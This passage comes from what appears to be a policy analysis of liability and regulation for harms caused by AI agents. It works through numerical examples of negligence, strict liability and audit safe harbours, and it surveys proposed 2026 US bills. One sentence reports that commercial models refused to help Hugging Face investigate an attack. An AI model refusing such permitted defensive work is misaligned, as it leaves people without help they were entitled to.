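| 0.5 | $18,300 | $20,000 | $32,200 | $20,000 |
| 0.4 | $13,900 | $30,000 | $32,200 | $20,000 |
| 0.3 | $8,100 | $46,700 | $8,100 | $46,700 |

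Negligence produces at least as much care as strict liability in every row, but victims do not always gain, because a careful firm owes them nothing for the accidents that still happen. When s is above a half, victims lose less under strict liability even though they suffer more accidents. When s is below about 0.37, the choice of rule makes no difference here, and the only remedies are to raise s or to make the firm take care in some other way.

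Negligence loses its advantage if nobody knows the standard. Suppose the firm thinks a court is equally likely to accept $10,000 of safeguards or to demand $32,200. Full care is then worth its cost only if s is above about 0.74. A firm with s = 0.5 spends $10,000, because the even chance of owing nothing makes this option much cheaper than full care. Under strict liability, the same firm would spend $18,300.

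Uncertainty about what a court will demand can also make firms too careful. If the court might demand spending of either $32,200 or $40,000, a firm with s = 1 spends $40,000 to be safe. Rich and easy-to-trace firms are the most likely to overspend in this way, while poor and hard-to-trace firms do too little.

Even a clear standard does not prevent overuse, as Shavell showed in 1980. A firm that takes full care pays $32,200 and ignores the remaining $20,000 of expected harm, so it will use an agent that is worth $40,000 to it but costs society $52,200. If it does this at twelve branches, society loses about $146,000 a year. Under strict liability, a firm with s = 0.75 would expect to pay $46,400 per branch and would give up the agent. Courts could in theory treat needless use of an agent as careless, but they would have to judge how much each agent is worth to the business.

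Courts have not settled how much testing or oversight an agent needs, and firms are adopting agents quickly. Both facts favour strict liability for now, at least for firms that victims can identify and that can pay. A negligence rule will become more attractive once standards are clear, particularly for permissions and backups, which courts can check easily.

### Safe harbours for audited firms

One way to make the standard clear is to create a safe harbour, a rule that spells out the standard and protects any firm that meets it. An audited firm would know its safeguards are enough, and a victim's lawyer would not have to argue about what a careful firm would have done.

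The result depends on how much the audit requires. Suppose firms outside the safe harbour face strict liability, and joining it requires the full $32,200 of safeguards plus a $5,000 audit fee. Firms then join if s is above about 0.47. The fee therefore keeps out some firms that would have met the same standard under an ordinary negligence rule.

If the audit demands only $10,000 of safeguards and costs nothing, it attracts firms with s above 0.1. Of these, firms with s below about 0.33 become more careful, but those with a higher s become less careful. The best firms cut their spending on safeguards from $32,200 to $10,000, which raises their risk of an accident from 2% to about 6%.

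Victims can lose even when safety improves. A firm with s = 0.3 that joins the weaker scheme raises its spending from $8,100 to $10,000, which prevents about $6,000 of expected harm. But it also stops paying the $20,000 of compensation that victims could previously expect, so their uncompensated losses rise from $46,700 to $60,700.

A milder version would presume that an audited firm took reasonable care, but let a victim overturn that presumption by showing what went wrong. The firm would still have some reason to be careful between audits, when it might give its agent new permissions. Firms would also have less certainty, so fewer would pay for the audit.

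### Lawsuits instead of new rules

In September 2026 the Trump administration strongly backed liability for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that safety is best guaranteed when AI's "creators are liable for what they build and generate", and warned against giving AI companies any exemption (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later he repeated that the government would not be a "liability shield" for them (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

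In the worked example, a promise not to weaken the law leaves s unchanged, so if s is 0.3, the firm still spends $8,100. Liability controls AI well only if victims can find the responsible company, prove their case and collect damages, and each of these may need new legislation. The law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and yet "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own.

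*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. The objection is fair, because liability does little about firms with no assets or losses too small for anyone to sue over.

At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The commitments include controls and audits, but a moral commitment gives victims no legal basis to sue.

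Relying on existing law costs little at first and doesn't delay any product. But companies must then guess for years what courts will require, which makes some firms too cautious and others careless, as the example with two possible standards shows.

### Making developers liable

The AI LEAD Act of 2025, one of several proposals in Congress to strengthen liability, would apply product liability law to AI systems. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary says the bill would let the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn.

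On 1 October 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call reports that Hawley had announced it as a measure against reckless design and deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language news report, lists terms that are stricter for developers than for operators. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage.

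The words "should have known" would help someone in Hugging Face's position, because OpenAI could not defend itself simply by saying it was unaware of the attack. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the drivers at the rental counters or the clinic's patients. It also imposes a negligence rule that has no settled standard and carries the threat of prison, so developers may remove useful skills as well as dangerous ones. Hugging Face ran into this problem when commercial models refused to help it investigate the attack.

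A week later, House Democrat Lori Trahan went further with a draft called the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm had urged Congress to adopt that standard for developers.

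Strict liability for a model's provider would spare victims from having to examine how the provider trained the model. It would also reach the companies best able to pay. Its main drawback depends on how much liability the deploying firms keep. Suppose the provider alone pays for accidents and can't see the firms' safeguards, so it charges the same fee whatever safeguards a firm has. The firms then spend nothing on safeguards, each annual fee rises by $100,000, and some firms give up agents that would be worth using with good safeguards. If the provider can require and check safeguards, it needs to add only $20,000 to each fee, and fewer firms give up their agents.

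A developer can build some safeguards into its product, such as making the agent wait for approval before it deletes anything, but it can't easily tell whether a clinic using the agent has working backups. A sensible version of strict liability for developers would therefore leave the deploying firm liable for its own carelessness. The victim could collect from the developer while the two companies argued over who was at fault.

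Strict liability would be hardest on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These developers often charge no fee, so they can't pass on the expected cost of accidents, and they can't supervise users. They might stop releasing such models or move abroad. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models because they help defenders and increase transparency. Others worry that users can remove the models' safety restrictions. If these developers were exempt, people harmed by an agent built on such a model would have to rely on whoever deployed it for compensation. In Tsoy's model, firms that use open-weight models also generally end up with less safety training overall.

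### Safety rules set in advance

A regulator can also require safeguards before anything goes wrong. Such a rule works even if s is zero, because it doesn't depend on a victim suing. It is the only reform considered here that could protect the florist without giving florists a new right to compensation. A rule that an agent may contact patients only by using phone numbers from an approved list would have been enough to protect the florist.

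Tsoy finds that requiring a minimum level of safety from either the provider or the firms never reduces total safety training. But firms may stop using the model if the minimum is too high for them, and the provider may leave the market. Fines for accidents have a similar drawback. Subsidies for safety training avoid this problem, but taxpayers have to pay for them. These results assume perfect enforcement, with well-designed audits and large fines.

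Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that, in a model with one provider and one firm, a weak rule can leave the final product less safe than no rule at all. For example, the provider may do less safety work because it expects the law to make the firm do some. In Tsoy's model, a stricter rule for firms makes the provider's training more valuable to them, so the provider does at least as much as before. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's simplified cost curve, and to their not directly modelling competition between firms or bargaining over fees.

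Neither model has been tested on real companies, so their disagreement is a reason to be cautious about whom to regulate. A rule that applies only to clinics might let providers become less careful. Minimum standards for both clinics and providers would make that harder.

Uniform rules can also waste money. Suppose a regulator requires $32,200 of safeguards for every agent, including one that could do at most $200,000 of harm. Without safeguards, that agent's expected harm is $20,000 a year, and the required spending would prevent only $16,000 of it. A firm that values the agent at $30,000 would abandon it, although society would gain from its use even with no safeguards. Rules for specific dangers, such as permanent deletion, would waste less but would need frequent revision.

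Federal proposals for advance rules mostly address much larger dangers. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The draft would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

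Overriding state laws would spare companies the expense of following many different rules, but third parties could lose some of their rights. For example, a broad override might void California's ban on blaming an AI system's autonomy. A federal duty of care could make up for this if victims could sue over a breach. If only the government could enforce the duty, victims would have to rely on officials to take up their cases.

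Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released another framework for catastrophic risks on the same day as Trahan's draft. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in November. They are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and company liability for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). Trump could veto them, but the two sides are closest on liability, since Bessent, Hawley and Trahan all want developers to pay. They have yet to agree on whether a careful developer should pay too, or on what share of the damages a clinic should pay if it let its agent delete records.
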